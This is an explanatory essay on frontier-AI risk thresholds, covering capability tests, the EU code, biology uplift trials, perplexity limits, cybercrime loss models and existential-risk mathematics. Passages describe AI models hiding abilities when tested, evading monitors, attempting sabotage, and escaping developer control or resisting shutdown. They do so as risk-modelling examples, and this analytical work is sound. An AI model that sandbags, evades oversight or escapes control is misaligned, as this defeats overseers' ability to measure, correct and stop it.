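*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes that companies first decide how much risk is too much, and then work out which AI abilities would push the risk past that limit. Koessler and colleagues point out that regulators in other industries already set such limits. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per hour of flight. For an aircraft that flew 3,000 hours a year, that would be at most three in a million per year. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

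To derive a capability threshold from the level of risk it tolerates, a company needs a risk model, which traces the steps from the AI system to the harm. Suppose a company decides that its AI models may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a biological attack that kills more than 10,000 people in the next 12 months.

- Five groups a year try to make such a weapon and ask the company's models for help.
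- Safeguards stop 90% of these groups from getting any useful help, so on average half a group a year gets it.
- The models can therefore raise a group's chance of success by at most 0.2 percentage points, because 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

The capability threshold is the ability level that gives a group those 0.2 points. If better safeguards stop 99% of groups, the company could accept a model that adds two points. If there are fifty groups instead of five, the limit falls to a tenth of what it was. A company that skips the first step and writes "significantly help" into its policy may be tolerating any of these levels of harm without knowing which.

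The limit in this example covers 12 months. This period is practical for AI because companies replace their models so often that an estimate for a decade would mostly concern systems nobody has built yet. A yearly figure is also easy to compare with limits for reactors or with a national risk register.

A 12-month limit can still mislead in two ways. If it applies to each model separately, a company that keeps four models in service could add four times the tolerated risk. And if a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, people can keep using copies long after the year ends. The company should then also estimate the risk for later years, because it can't withdraw the model if the estimate is too low.

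### The case for testing ability alone

Companies can test a model's ability before they release it by asking it to plan an experiment or break into a practice network and comparing its results with those of human experts. Nobody can similarly test how many terrorists will use the model next year. Koessler and colleagues accept that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. They recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, and use risk thresholds to help set them but not as the only basis for a decision.

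They also list other difficulties with risk thresholds. A general-purpose system can do both good and harm, so someone has to decide how to weigh the two. A company that wants to release a model also has a reason to produce a low risk estimate. If the formula multiplies several uncertain numbers, the company could do this by lowering each one slightly.

But a company can also skew a capability test, for example by making little effort to bring out what the model can do. Testing has also become harder. In February, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its automated-research threshold. It admitted that ruling out a crossing was increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Its August Risk Report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that knows it is being tested might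 hide what it can do.

The main objection to relying on capability thresholds alone is that they don't state how much harm a developer will tolerate. Koessler and colleagues think that writing this limit down beforehand would make it harder for a company to decide, after seeing a profitable model's test results, that the risk was acceptable all along. It would also let a company spend its safety budget more consistently, because spending on biology and on cybersecurity would have to meet the same standard.

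Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that AI carries "some fixed, random probability of disaster", because the danger depends on how developers build and guard their systems. This is a good argument against quoting a single probability for AI in general, but not against risk thresholds, which apply after a company has chosen its safeguards. A company could publish two estimates of the risk over the next 12 months, one with the safeguards and one without, to show how much the safeguards reduce the risk.

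On current evidence, Koessler and colleagues' compromise is better than either kind of threshold alone. Even if the number of groups in the hypothetical example is wrong by a factor of ten, writing it down lets outsiders see which assumption matters most and ask the company to defend it.

### The European Union's code of practice

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code.

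Signatories must define "systemic risk tiers" for each serious danger they identify, or use another criterion if tiers are unsuitable. The tiers must be measurable and based at least partly on what a model can do, and may also include estimates of risk. At least one tier must be a level that the model has not yet reached. Signatories must also explain how they use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and must allow a safety margin for errors in their tests and for safeguards that fail. If the risk isn't acceptable, they must not go ahead until they have reduced it.

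Unlike the companies' own thresholds, the code requires signatories to estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has already reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability for each date, and they must explain their assumptions. For example, a company might forecast a 50% chance of reaching its next tier within 12 months. Outsiders could later check whether the company tended to reach tiers sooner than it had forecast.

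Danger thresholds, like the forecasts of when AI will outperform top experts, concern abilities, so a forecast of harm must also include the chance that somebody uses the ability to cause harm. If that chance is 2% a year, a model with the ability from the start of 2027 adds about eight percentage points to the risk by the end of 2030, while one with it from the start of 2029 adds about four.

The code requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of each danger, but the estimates can be in words or broad bands. It also lets each company choose how much risk to accept, as long as it justifies the choice. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate bodies to make that choice, because the public bears most of the harm.

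### What tests in biology show

Biological weapons best illustrate the gap between ability and risk, because researchers have tested both models and people. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards, called ASL-3 protections, for Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for helping people who have basic training make weapons, though it had not established that the model had done so.

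Part of the evidence came from a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet. The trial showed that the model could improve a written plan, but it didn't test whether someone with the plan could grow a virus.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. In a real laboratory, the participants attempted tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether they completed a core set of those tasks.

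| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so the true effect could have been anything from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit.

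The trial measured uplift, the increase in a person's chance of success that comes from using AI. It is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists within a few weeks, but weaker evidence that the models gave no help, because so few people in either group finished the core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI finished them, as did five of the 76 without. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from nine percentage points worse with AI to six points better, so the results are compatible with AI nearly doubling the completion rate.

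Anthropic's caution is therefore consistent with the trial's result. A company that activates safeguards because it can't rule out a danger should expect some of those dangers to turn out to be small. The comparison does show that a high score on a written test can greatly overstate what a novice will manage in a laboratory.

Most parts of the risk remain unmeasured. The trial did not cover:

- how many people will try to make a biological weapon in a given year
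- whether they could get the materials and avoid detection
- how much AI would help a trained biologist, who might be far more likely than a novice to finish
- how many people would die if they released the weapon.

In RAND's terms, the trial gives a partial estimate of vulnerability for one kind of attacker. The added risk also depends on the number of attempts, so if uplift doubles a group's chance of success, a hundred similar attempts a year add a hundred times as much risk as one. Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, so the result can't establish that late-2026 models are safe. It may not even be a useful upper limit on their uplift, since a newer model could guide a novice through a failed experiment that an older one misdiagnosed.

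Researchers could use the same method to test a model's safeguards. They could give one group the model with its safeguards on, a second group the model without them, and a third only the internet. If the safeguards worked, the first group would do no better than the third, even if the second did much better. A capability test of the model without safeguards would give the same result however good the safeguards were, much as FEMA's fixed vulnerability score would not change if a city improved its defences.

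### Limits on how well a model predicts text

In late 2026 OpenAI proposed a limit that is further removed from any particular harm. On 22 November its chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. Its loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the piece that came next. Perplexity is another way of expressing the same quantity. A perplexity of ten means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as an even choice among ten options, so lower is better.

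Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman backed perplexity as the measure but did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, said the proposal amounted to having no limits.

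On 4 December, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and welcomed the idea of shared measures. But Kaplan argued that loss would make a poor limit because it does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts at tasks such as writing code. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the loss figures for several OpenAI models, along with their scores on Anthropic's version of a broad index of ability.

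| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A rule that stopped any model with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Loss also missed most of several years' progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's own graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Companies also calculate loss on different texts and divide them up differently, so their figures can't be compared directly.

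Kaplan had two further objections, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report. A company could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. And a limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Kaplan would track loss together with a fully trained model's overall ability, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

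A limit on loss would be a poor measure of risk because it leaves out the people who might misuse a model, the defences against them, the harm that could result and the period in which it could happen. Loss is also only loosely linked to ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, that nobody predicted which skills would appear at which level of loss. The limit might still reduce risk by slowing progress and giving researchers more time to work on alignment, but a government could not use it to compare the risk from AI with the risk from a pandemic.

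Kaplan's measures are closer to the parts of risk. Overall ability still describes only what a model can do, but a model's skill at evading monitors affects vulnerability, because it changes the chance that attempted sabotage succeeds. Suppose a company's models attempt serious sabotage 20 times a year and its monitors miss 1% of the attempts. The company can expect one undetected attempt every five years. If a new model evades the monitors 10% of the time, the company can expect two a year. Either figure depends on how often the models attempt sabotage, which a test of evasion skill does not measure.

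## Estimating a year's losses from AI-assisted cybercrime

AI developers' safety thresholds mostly leave out how many people will misuse a model and how much harm they will do in a year. The research group SaferAI has tried to estimate both for cybercrime. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, compare the yearly losses from nine kinds of attack with and without AI. For each kind,

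yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success.

The first two parts give the number of attempts in a year. They replace RAND's threat probability, which suits a rare bombing better than a crime that happens thousands of times a year. The chance of success is what RAND calls vulnerability, and the loss per success is the impact.

### How small increases multiply

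In an invented example, 200 criminal groups each attempt 50 attacks a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The yearly loss is 200 × 50 × 0.02 × $1 million, or $200 million. If AI raises these figures to 260 groups, 60 attempts per group, a 2.5% success rate and $1.1 million per success, the yearly loss becomes $429 million. No figure has grown by more than 30%, but the loss has more than doubled because the increases multiply (1.3 × 1.2 × 1.25 × 1.1 = 2.145).

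The last column of the table gives the loss if a safeguard returns one part to its pre-AI level and the others don't change.

| Part | Without AI | With AI | Safeguards that act on it | Loss if this part alone returns to its old level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 200 | 260 | Arrests, checks on who uses AI models | $330 million |
| Attempts per group | 50 | 60 | Usage limits, account bans | $358 million |
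| Chance of success | 2% | 2.5% | Patches, two-step logins, divided networks | $343 million |
| Loss per success | $1 million | $1.1 million | Offline backups, rehearsed recovery | $390 million |

A safeguard can also lower a part of the risk below its old level. If better patching cut an attack's chance of success from 2.5% to 1.25%, the loss would fall to about $215 million, close to the figure without AI.

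An AI developer's safeguards affect all four parts at once, since a group that can't use the model gets no help from it. If safeguards kept four-fifths of the groups from using AI, a fifth of the extra $229 million would remain, and the yearly loss would be about $246 million. Murray and colleagues assume for now that every attacker has full access to the AI, because determined attackers can get round most safeguards. They suggest that later versions of their estimate could multiply the risk by the chance that an attacker gets full access. That factor should apply only to the extra loss, because the groups were already doing $200 million of damage a year without AI.

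### Choosing nine scenarios

SaferAI's researchers began by combining types of attacker, target and method. Their lists alone would produce 560 combinations (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*). They dropped unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking power stations, and favoured attacks that were already common. They ranked attackers on a RAND scale from 1 (amateurs) to 5 (the most capable states).

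| Attack | Attacker level | Typical target | Estimated effect of late-2025 AI on yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and invoice fraud | 1 | Small and medium-sized firms | Largest rise |
| Data theft with bought passwords | 2 | Clinics, law firms, regional banks | Rise |
| Stealing logins to sell to other criminals | 2 | Small and medium-sized firms | Rise |
| Flooding a website with traffic | 3 | Banks, shops, telecoms companies | Rise |
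| Ransomware | 3 | Small and medium-sized firms | Rise |
| Ransomware | 3 | Large companies | Fall |
| Sabotage | 4 | A regional electricity company | Rise |
| Sabotage | 4 | A large electricity company | Rise |
| Espionage | 5 | A missile and aircraft maker | Fall |

The researchers included only attacks in which they expected AI to make a real difference, so seven rises out of nine are weak evidence about cybercrime in general. The sum of the nine losses is also not a world total.

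### A baseline for ransomware

Murray and colleagues show their full working for ransomware attacks on firms with 75 to 250 employees. A group of about ten criminals gets in through an unpatched flaw of the kind that EPSS scores. The group copies the firm's files, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom.

| Part, without AI | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
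| Groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Ransom, averaged over all successful attacks | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Cost of recovery | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

To count the groups, the researchers started with about 700 "affiliates", criminals who use ransomware supplied by others. They assumed that about 200 of these were ten-person groups and that 40% of those attacked firms of this size. Of the 80 groups left, they assumed that 40% both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those got in through software flaws, which leaves about ten groups. Their sources give widely different figures for some of these shares, so the estimate ranges from one group to forty.

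The chance of success was estimated by dividing the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Two preparatory steps are assumed to succeed. The attackers must then get in (60%), run their code (50%), gain administrator rights (70%), explore the network (85%), spread to other machines (65%), gather data (90%), keep remote control (90%), send the data out (85%) and encrypt the files (80%). Each percentage assumes that the earlier steps have worked, so the chance that the whole attack succeeds is their product, 6.4%.

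About 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000, or $165,000 per successful attack. Adding the cost of recovery brings the loss to roughly $0.8 million. The baseline is therefore 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

The number of attempts is a weak point in the estimate. Murray and colleagues got 150 a year from the hours a group can work, 350 from past attacks and 400 from the income a group needs, and settled on 200. The 350 assumes three or four successful attacks per criminal per year, or about 35 per group. But some of the records count affiliates, and elsewhere the calculation treats each affiliate as a whole group. The baseline is about $280 million if an affiliate is one member of a group and about $28 million if it is a whole group. The published figure lies between them.

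A cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline. To test this kind of review, the researchers sent one expert twelve probabilities, three of them deliberately wrong and backed by false reasoning. The expert objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but the test was small, with only three errors and one reviewer.

### From benchmark scores to uplift

Nobody has measured how much AI helps a ransomware group, so Murray and colleagues asked experts to infer it from two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. The experts saw five tasks of increasing difficulty from the relevant benchmark. For each task, they assumed it was the hardest one an AI system could reliably do, then estimated one part of the formula for criminals with that system.

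The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert had to supply 50 sets of figures, one for each of ten parts and steps of the attack at each of five levels of ability. A set contained a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts then discussed their answers and estimated everything again. The exercise took eight weeks and cost about $10,000, so the researchers did it only for ransomware against smaller firms. For the other eight scenarios, they used estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model, which played five experts with different backgrounds.

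The researchers then had to carry the experts' uncertainty through to the total. Multiplying all the low ends of the baseline ranges gives a yearly loss of about $29,000, and multiplying all the high ends gives about $16 billion. Neither is a sensible limit, because the parts are very unlikely to be all low or all high together. The researchers therefore had a computer pick one expert at random, draw a value for each part from that expert's ranges, and multiply the values. Using one expert at a time kept a pessimist's answers together. For the simulated experts, the computer repeated this process 100,000 times.

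### What the estimates show

The next table uses the simulated experts' most likely values for ransomware against smaller firms, multiplied in the same way as the baseline. The last column is for an AI system that can do every task in both benchmarks.

| Part | No AI | AI of late 2025 | AI that can do every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
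| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Loss per success | $0.8 million | $0.9 million | $0.95 million |
| Yearly loss | $102 million | about $260 million | about $590 million |

Most of the first increase comes from a higher chance of success, so better patching and network security would reduce it more than limiting the number of attempts. No single factor contributed most in all nine scenarios, and attempts per attacker did not contribute most in any of them. The simulated experts thought that the risk of arrest and a lack of equipment would limit how many attempts each attacker made.

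The full simulation gives much wider results. For the AI of late 2025, the most likely yearly loss is $103 million, with a 90% range from $9 million to $1.7 billion. For AI that can do every task, it is $196 million, with a range from $30 million to $2.9 billion. Comparing the $103 million with the $102 million baseline does not show AI's effect, because the baseline is the product of the most likely values. In the simulation, most draws include at least one step with a poor chance of success, so the most likely total is well below such a product.

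Human experts estimated much larger increases for the same scenario, in some comparisons more than ten times as large. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. If the human estimates are more accurate, the estimates for the other eight scenarios probably understate AI's effect. Some human answers were also unreliable. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

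The two falls, for espionage and for ransomware against large companies, may be partly due to the method. The simulated experts argued that AI would sometimes mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, and that alone can lower an average. Murray and colleagues calculate an average as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. With a range of 1 to 40 groups and a most likely value of 10, the average is 13.5. If the range narrows to 5 to 15 and the most likely value stays at 10, the average drops to 10, and the estimated loss falls by about a quarter.

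Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The column for late 2025 is also out of date, since it describes AI that could do 55% of Cybench tasks and 12.5% of BountyBench tasks.

### Attackers who follow profit

The parts of the formula are estimated separately, but criminals choose their work partly by what it pays. Suppose an attempt costs a group $3,500, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success brings in $200,000. The average attempt earns $4,000, a profit of $500. If AI raises the success rate to 2.5% and the amount each success brings in to $220,000, the average attempt earns $5,500, a profit of $2,000. Earnings have risen by 38%, but profit has quadrupled, which may draw in far more groups than anyone estimated when asked only about the number of groups. The SaferAI researchers acknowledge that they do not model this link between profit and the number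 of groups.

Defenders react too. Companies that lose more money may spend more on security, and a government might step in if losses became very large. Attackers may also run out of easy victims. Murray and colleagues keep defences fixed because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. That is plausible for a small firm that rarely patches its software, but less so for a bank. Profit-seeking attackers push the true loss above the estimate and better defences pull it down, so it isn't clear whether the estimate is too high or too low.

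The terrorists Brown and Cox describe, who switch targets when defences change, pose a similar problem. Criminals also learn from failure. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out that a hundred failed phishing attempts shape the next one, so treating attempts as independent understates the chance that one eventually succeeds.

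SaferAI's researchers agree that the fixed parts are probably the method's biggest drawback. They could link the parts with copulas, mathematical functions that would make a high success rate more likely when there are many attackers. Experts would then also have to estimate the strength of each link, and the researchers are unsure whether poor estimates would be better than none.

### Asking experts for the total

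Some critics would skip the formula, give experts a detailed description of an AI system and ask how much loss it will cause per year. The experts could then consider profits, defences and government action together. The critics also argue that agreement on narrow questions can be misleading. If experts agree about every part but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together. The formula hides this disagreement because the organisers chose its structure.

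SaferAI's researchers reply that experts find narrow questions easier to think about, and that some older studies found breaking a question down gave better estimates. Two people asked for a total may also picture different attacks, so their answers may differ even if they agree on the facts. A total on its own also wouldn't show which part AI had increased. The researchers concede that combining the narrow answers might cancel the gain in accuracy. They would like to try both methods and use the direct estimates to check the formula.

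Their reply is convincing for choosing between safeguards, because a bank deciding between patches and backups needs estimates of the separate parts. It is a weaker defence of the total estimate. A fair test would be to have one group of experts estimate the parts and another estimate next year's total, then compare both results with the recorded losses. The methodology paper says that if a model predicts a tenfold rise and yearly records show none, analysts should review the model's assumptions. SaferAI has not yet checked its estimates against records of real incidents.

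### Loss of control, which has no baseline

Criminals used ransomware before they had help from AI, so analysts have a baseline to multiply. The risk of losing control of an AI system is zero without AI, so multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero. Murray and colleagues meet the same difficulty with new crimes, such as amateurs sabotaging a uranium plant, which have no attackers or attempts in the baseline. In such cases, analysts have to estimate the probability itself instead of an increase.

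Touzet and colleagues recommend starting with the scenario. They sketch a "bow-tie" diagram centred on the moment when people lose effective control of a powerful AI agent. The left side shows possible causes, such as an AI system that deceives its developers, and barriers that might prevent the loss of control, such as limits on computing power. The right side shows the consequences, such as the system acquiring resources for its own goals, and barriers that might contain them, such as an internationally coordinated shutdown. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* maps pathways for both sudden and gradual loss of control. Neither the diagram nor the maps include numbers, so both describe hazards in Kaplan and Garrick's sense.

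With no past cases to count, the probabilities would have to come mainly from experts, and the links between steps would matter even more than in cybercrime. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI system tries to escape its developer's control in the next 12 months, a 20% chance that monitors miss the attempt, and a 5% chance that nobody can stop the system afterwards. Multiplying these gives 0.1%. But a system that can fool its monitors may also be good at resisting a shutdown. If there is a 50% chance that nobody can stop such a system, the result rises tenfold to 1%. Touzet and colleagues suggest Bayesian networks, diagrams that show how the probability of each event depends on others. Here, the monitoring and shutdown steps could both depend on how capable the system is.

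Analysts would also need to correct the experts' figures as tests and incidents provide more information, as Touzet and colleagues recommend. Developers could count the escape attempts that monitors catch, and stage their own to see how many the monitors miss. Nobody can safely test the last step at full scale, so it would remain the least certain. Touzet and colleagues also warn that AI systems may come to hide their abilities in tests, which would make an estimate based on test scores too low.

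The result would also need a different unit, because a yearly average is a poor measure of rare, enormous losses. Murray and colleagues accept that their method probably understates extreme losses, and that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm will exceed a stated amount. For loss of control, that would mean the chance of a specified catastrophe within 12 months. A gradual loss of control would be harder still to estimate, because Murray and colleagues don't claim that their method covers harms that spread slowly through society, such as disruption to jobs.

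Other industries do not rely on probabilities alone. An airliner must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is. The US Navy's submarine safety programme does not accept probabilistic estimates as grounds for certification, because nobody can verify them. Touzet and colleagues want AI regulation to combine probabilities with guarantees of this kind. Developers cannot yet provide such guarantees, because they train AI models on data instead of designing each part, and cannot fully explain how the models work. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems that can be proven safe.

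## The value of lowering risk for one period or for good

A safeguard that works for a year may leave every later year as dangerous as before. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad calculates how much this matters when the harm is human extinction. He starts from a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, which assumes that each century humanity survives has the same value, v, and that each century carries the same risk of existential catastrophe, r. The model also treats every such catastrophe as extinction, so nothing of value follows one.

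The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future, including this century, is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% a century the future is worth 4v, and at 0.1% it is worth 999v.

Suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later centuries as they were. The chance of getting through this century rises by f × r. Getting through it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for the future beyond, which comes to v/r. The gain is therefore

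f × r × v/r = f × v.

In this model, cutting the risk by a tenth has the same value whether the risk is high or low. If the risk is 20%, the cut raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, and survival is worth 5v, so the gain is 0.1v. If the risk is 2%, the cut adds only 0.2 points, but survival is worth 50v, so the gain is again 0.1v. A high risk in later centuries shortens the future that the cut would save, so the model doesn't support the conclusion, usual among people who think the risk is high, that reducing it matters more. In RAND's terms, later risk lowers the impact of extinction today.

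The next table shows what different reductions achieve when the risk starts at 20% a century.

| Reduction in risk | Value of the future | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4v | – |
| A tenth, this century only | 4.1v | 0.1v |
| Half, this century only | 4.5v | 0.5v |
| All of it, this century only | 5v | 1v |
| A tenth, in every century | 4.56v | 0.56v |
| Half, in every century | 9v | 5v |

Halving the risk permanently is worth ten times as much as halving it for one century, but "halved the risk" could mean either.

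High risk looks like an even weaker reason to act when cuts are measured in percentage points. Taking one point off a 20% risk adds 0.05v, while taking one off a 2% risk adds 0.5v. Later centuries might also be worth more than this one, because more people could live better lives. If the Nth century is worth N² times as much as the present one, cutting this century's risk by a tenth adds 4.5v when the risk is 20% a century, but about 50,000v when it is 0.2%.

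### If the danger soon passes

The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", when a civilisation can destroy itself with its technology but has not yet learned to control it. If humanity survives this period, the risk falls. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, and v is the value of one century. Surviving this century is then worth 1,000v. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, so the gain is 20v. This is 200 times the gain from the same cut if the risk stayed at 20% in every later century.

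The result depends heavily on how long the perilous period lasts and how far the risk then falls. The table shows the gain from cutting this century's risk by a tenth, if risk stays at 20% per century until the period ends. The rows for two centuries or more are from Thorstad.

| Length of perilous period | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2v | 20v | 200v |
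| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 5 centuries | 0.9v | 8.3v | 82v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v | 27v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

The journal version of the paper, *High risk, low reward*, compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

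Nobody knows which row and column apply, and this uncertainty strengthens the case for reducing risk. If risk has a 10% chance of dropping to 0.1% after this century and otherwise stays at 20%, the expected gain is 0.1 × 20v + 0.9 × 0.1v, or about 2.1v. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) similarly replies to a related paper by Thorstad that even a low chance of reaching near-zero risk keeps the expected value very large.

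Uncertainty about a constant risk works in the same direction. *Extinction risk and longtermism* considers the economist Nicholas Stern's figure of 0.1% a year alongside Yew-Kwang Ng's suggestion that this is at least ten times too high. The chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 0.005% at Stern's rate and 37% at a tenth of it. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should put the chance at 18%, the same as under a steady rate of 0.017% a year. Nearly all of that 18% comes from the lower rate, because survival for 10,000 years is so unlikely at the higher one.

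### Reasons to expect a fall in risk

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, more patient and more united. Thorstad objects that neither explains why this should happen soon or how it would cut the risk so much. If a country with 5% of the world's people began to act for everyone, it would have at most twenty times as many lives to protect. Thorstad considers that change far too small to explain a 200-fold fall in risk, from 20% to 0.1%.

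Leopold Aschenbrenner gave an economic argument for a time of perils, in which risk first rises with growth and then falls. As societies get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. Thorstad thought this was one of the best arguments for that view, but pointed out that in Aschenbrenner's model the risk comes from consumption, whereas the dangers people fear most, such as misaligned AI and engineered diseases, come from technology. The model also assumes that society spends the ideal amount on safety, although each country would rather leave the cost to others.

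In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) answer the first of these objections with a new model in which technology itself raises the risk. They still find that risk eventually falls if the benefit of extra consumption declines quickly enough. Their planner can care little about the distant future but must still balance consumption and safety correctly, so Thorstad's doubt about real governments remains.

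Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimates that natural disasters make up a tiny share of the risk. Thorstad doubts that a superintelligent machine in control of the Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists". *Space settlement and the time of perils* replies that humans, like other species, are more likely to survive if they are widely distributed. This is a good reply for disasters that stay on one planet. For protection against an AI system that can build rockets, humans would probably have to settle around different stars, which Thorstad expects to take many millennia.

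Thorstad's papers set aside the argument that matters most to many people who worry about AI, that AI could itself end the time of perils. The topic page *Time of perils* lists several of the researcher Carl Shulman's arguments for this, including that AI systems that shared human goals could block those that did not, and that AI police might enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

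Bernard (2023), in *Charting the precipice*, breaks this argument into 18 premises. One is that the AI must be able to solve the other existential risks as well as its own, and keep them solved. If all 18 premises were necessary and each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all were true would be 1.8%. Bernard gives no such figures and accepts that some premises may be unnecessary, but considers it reasonable to give the argument as a whole a low probability. Anyone who relies on this argument alone may be basing their decisions on a chance of less than 1%.

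History gives little guidance on how risk will change. In the comments on Thorstad's blog post, also called *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, one reader argued that risk was low for most of the past, so a return to low risk would be no stranger than a permanent rise. Another replied that risk might also rise and fall repeatedly, and that a short peril followed by lasting safety is one of many possible patterns. These fair points make it hard to dismiss the time of perils hypothesis, but they don't identify a mechanism that would end the period of high risk.

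### Existential security

Ord's goal is "existential security", a state in which existential risk "is low and stays low". According to the summary in *What is existential security*, Ord separates preserving humanity's potential, by getting through the immediate dangers, from protecting it, by building lasting safeguards. He compares preserving it to fighting the latest fire, and protecting it to making sure fire never again poses a serious threat.

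Even a small risk makes a catastrophe certain eventually if it stays constant. In Ord's example, the risk starts at 1% a century and falls by a tenth every century (1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on), which leaves about a 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. The risk also has to fall fast enough. If it were 1% in the first century, a half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, a catastrophe would still be certain eventually, even though the risk would keep falling for ever.

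If humanity's time is limited, a very low constant risk is enough to keep the total risk low. *What is existential security* gives the example of a risk of one in 100 trillion a year for the trillion years until the last stars die, which adds up to about 1%. Ord describes the total as a budget that each generation draws on. Lasting institutions could help humanity stay within that budget, because a single effort to build them would lower the risk in many centuries.

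### What a claim of success has to state

The same cut of a tenth was worth 0.1v, 0.56v or 20v, depending on how long it lasted and what came afterwards. A claim that some measure has succeeded therefore has to state:

- the harm it is meant to prevent
- the level of risk that people will tolerate
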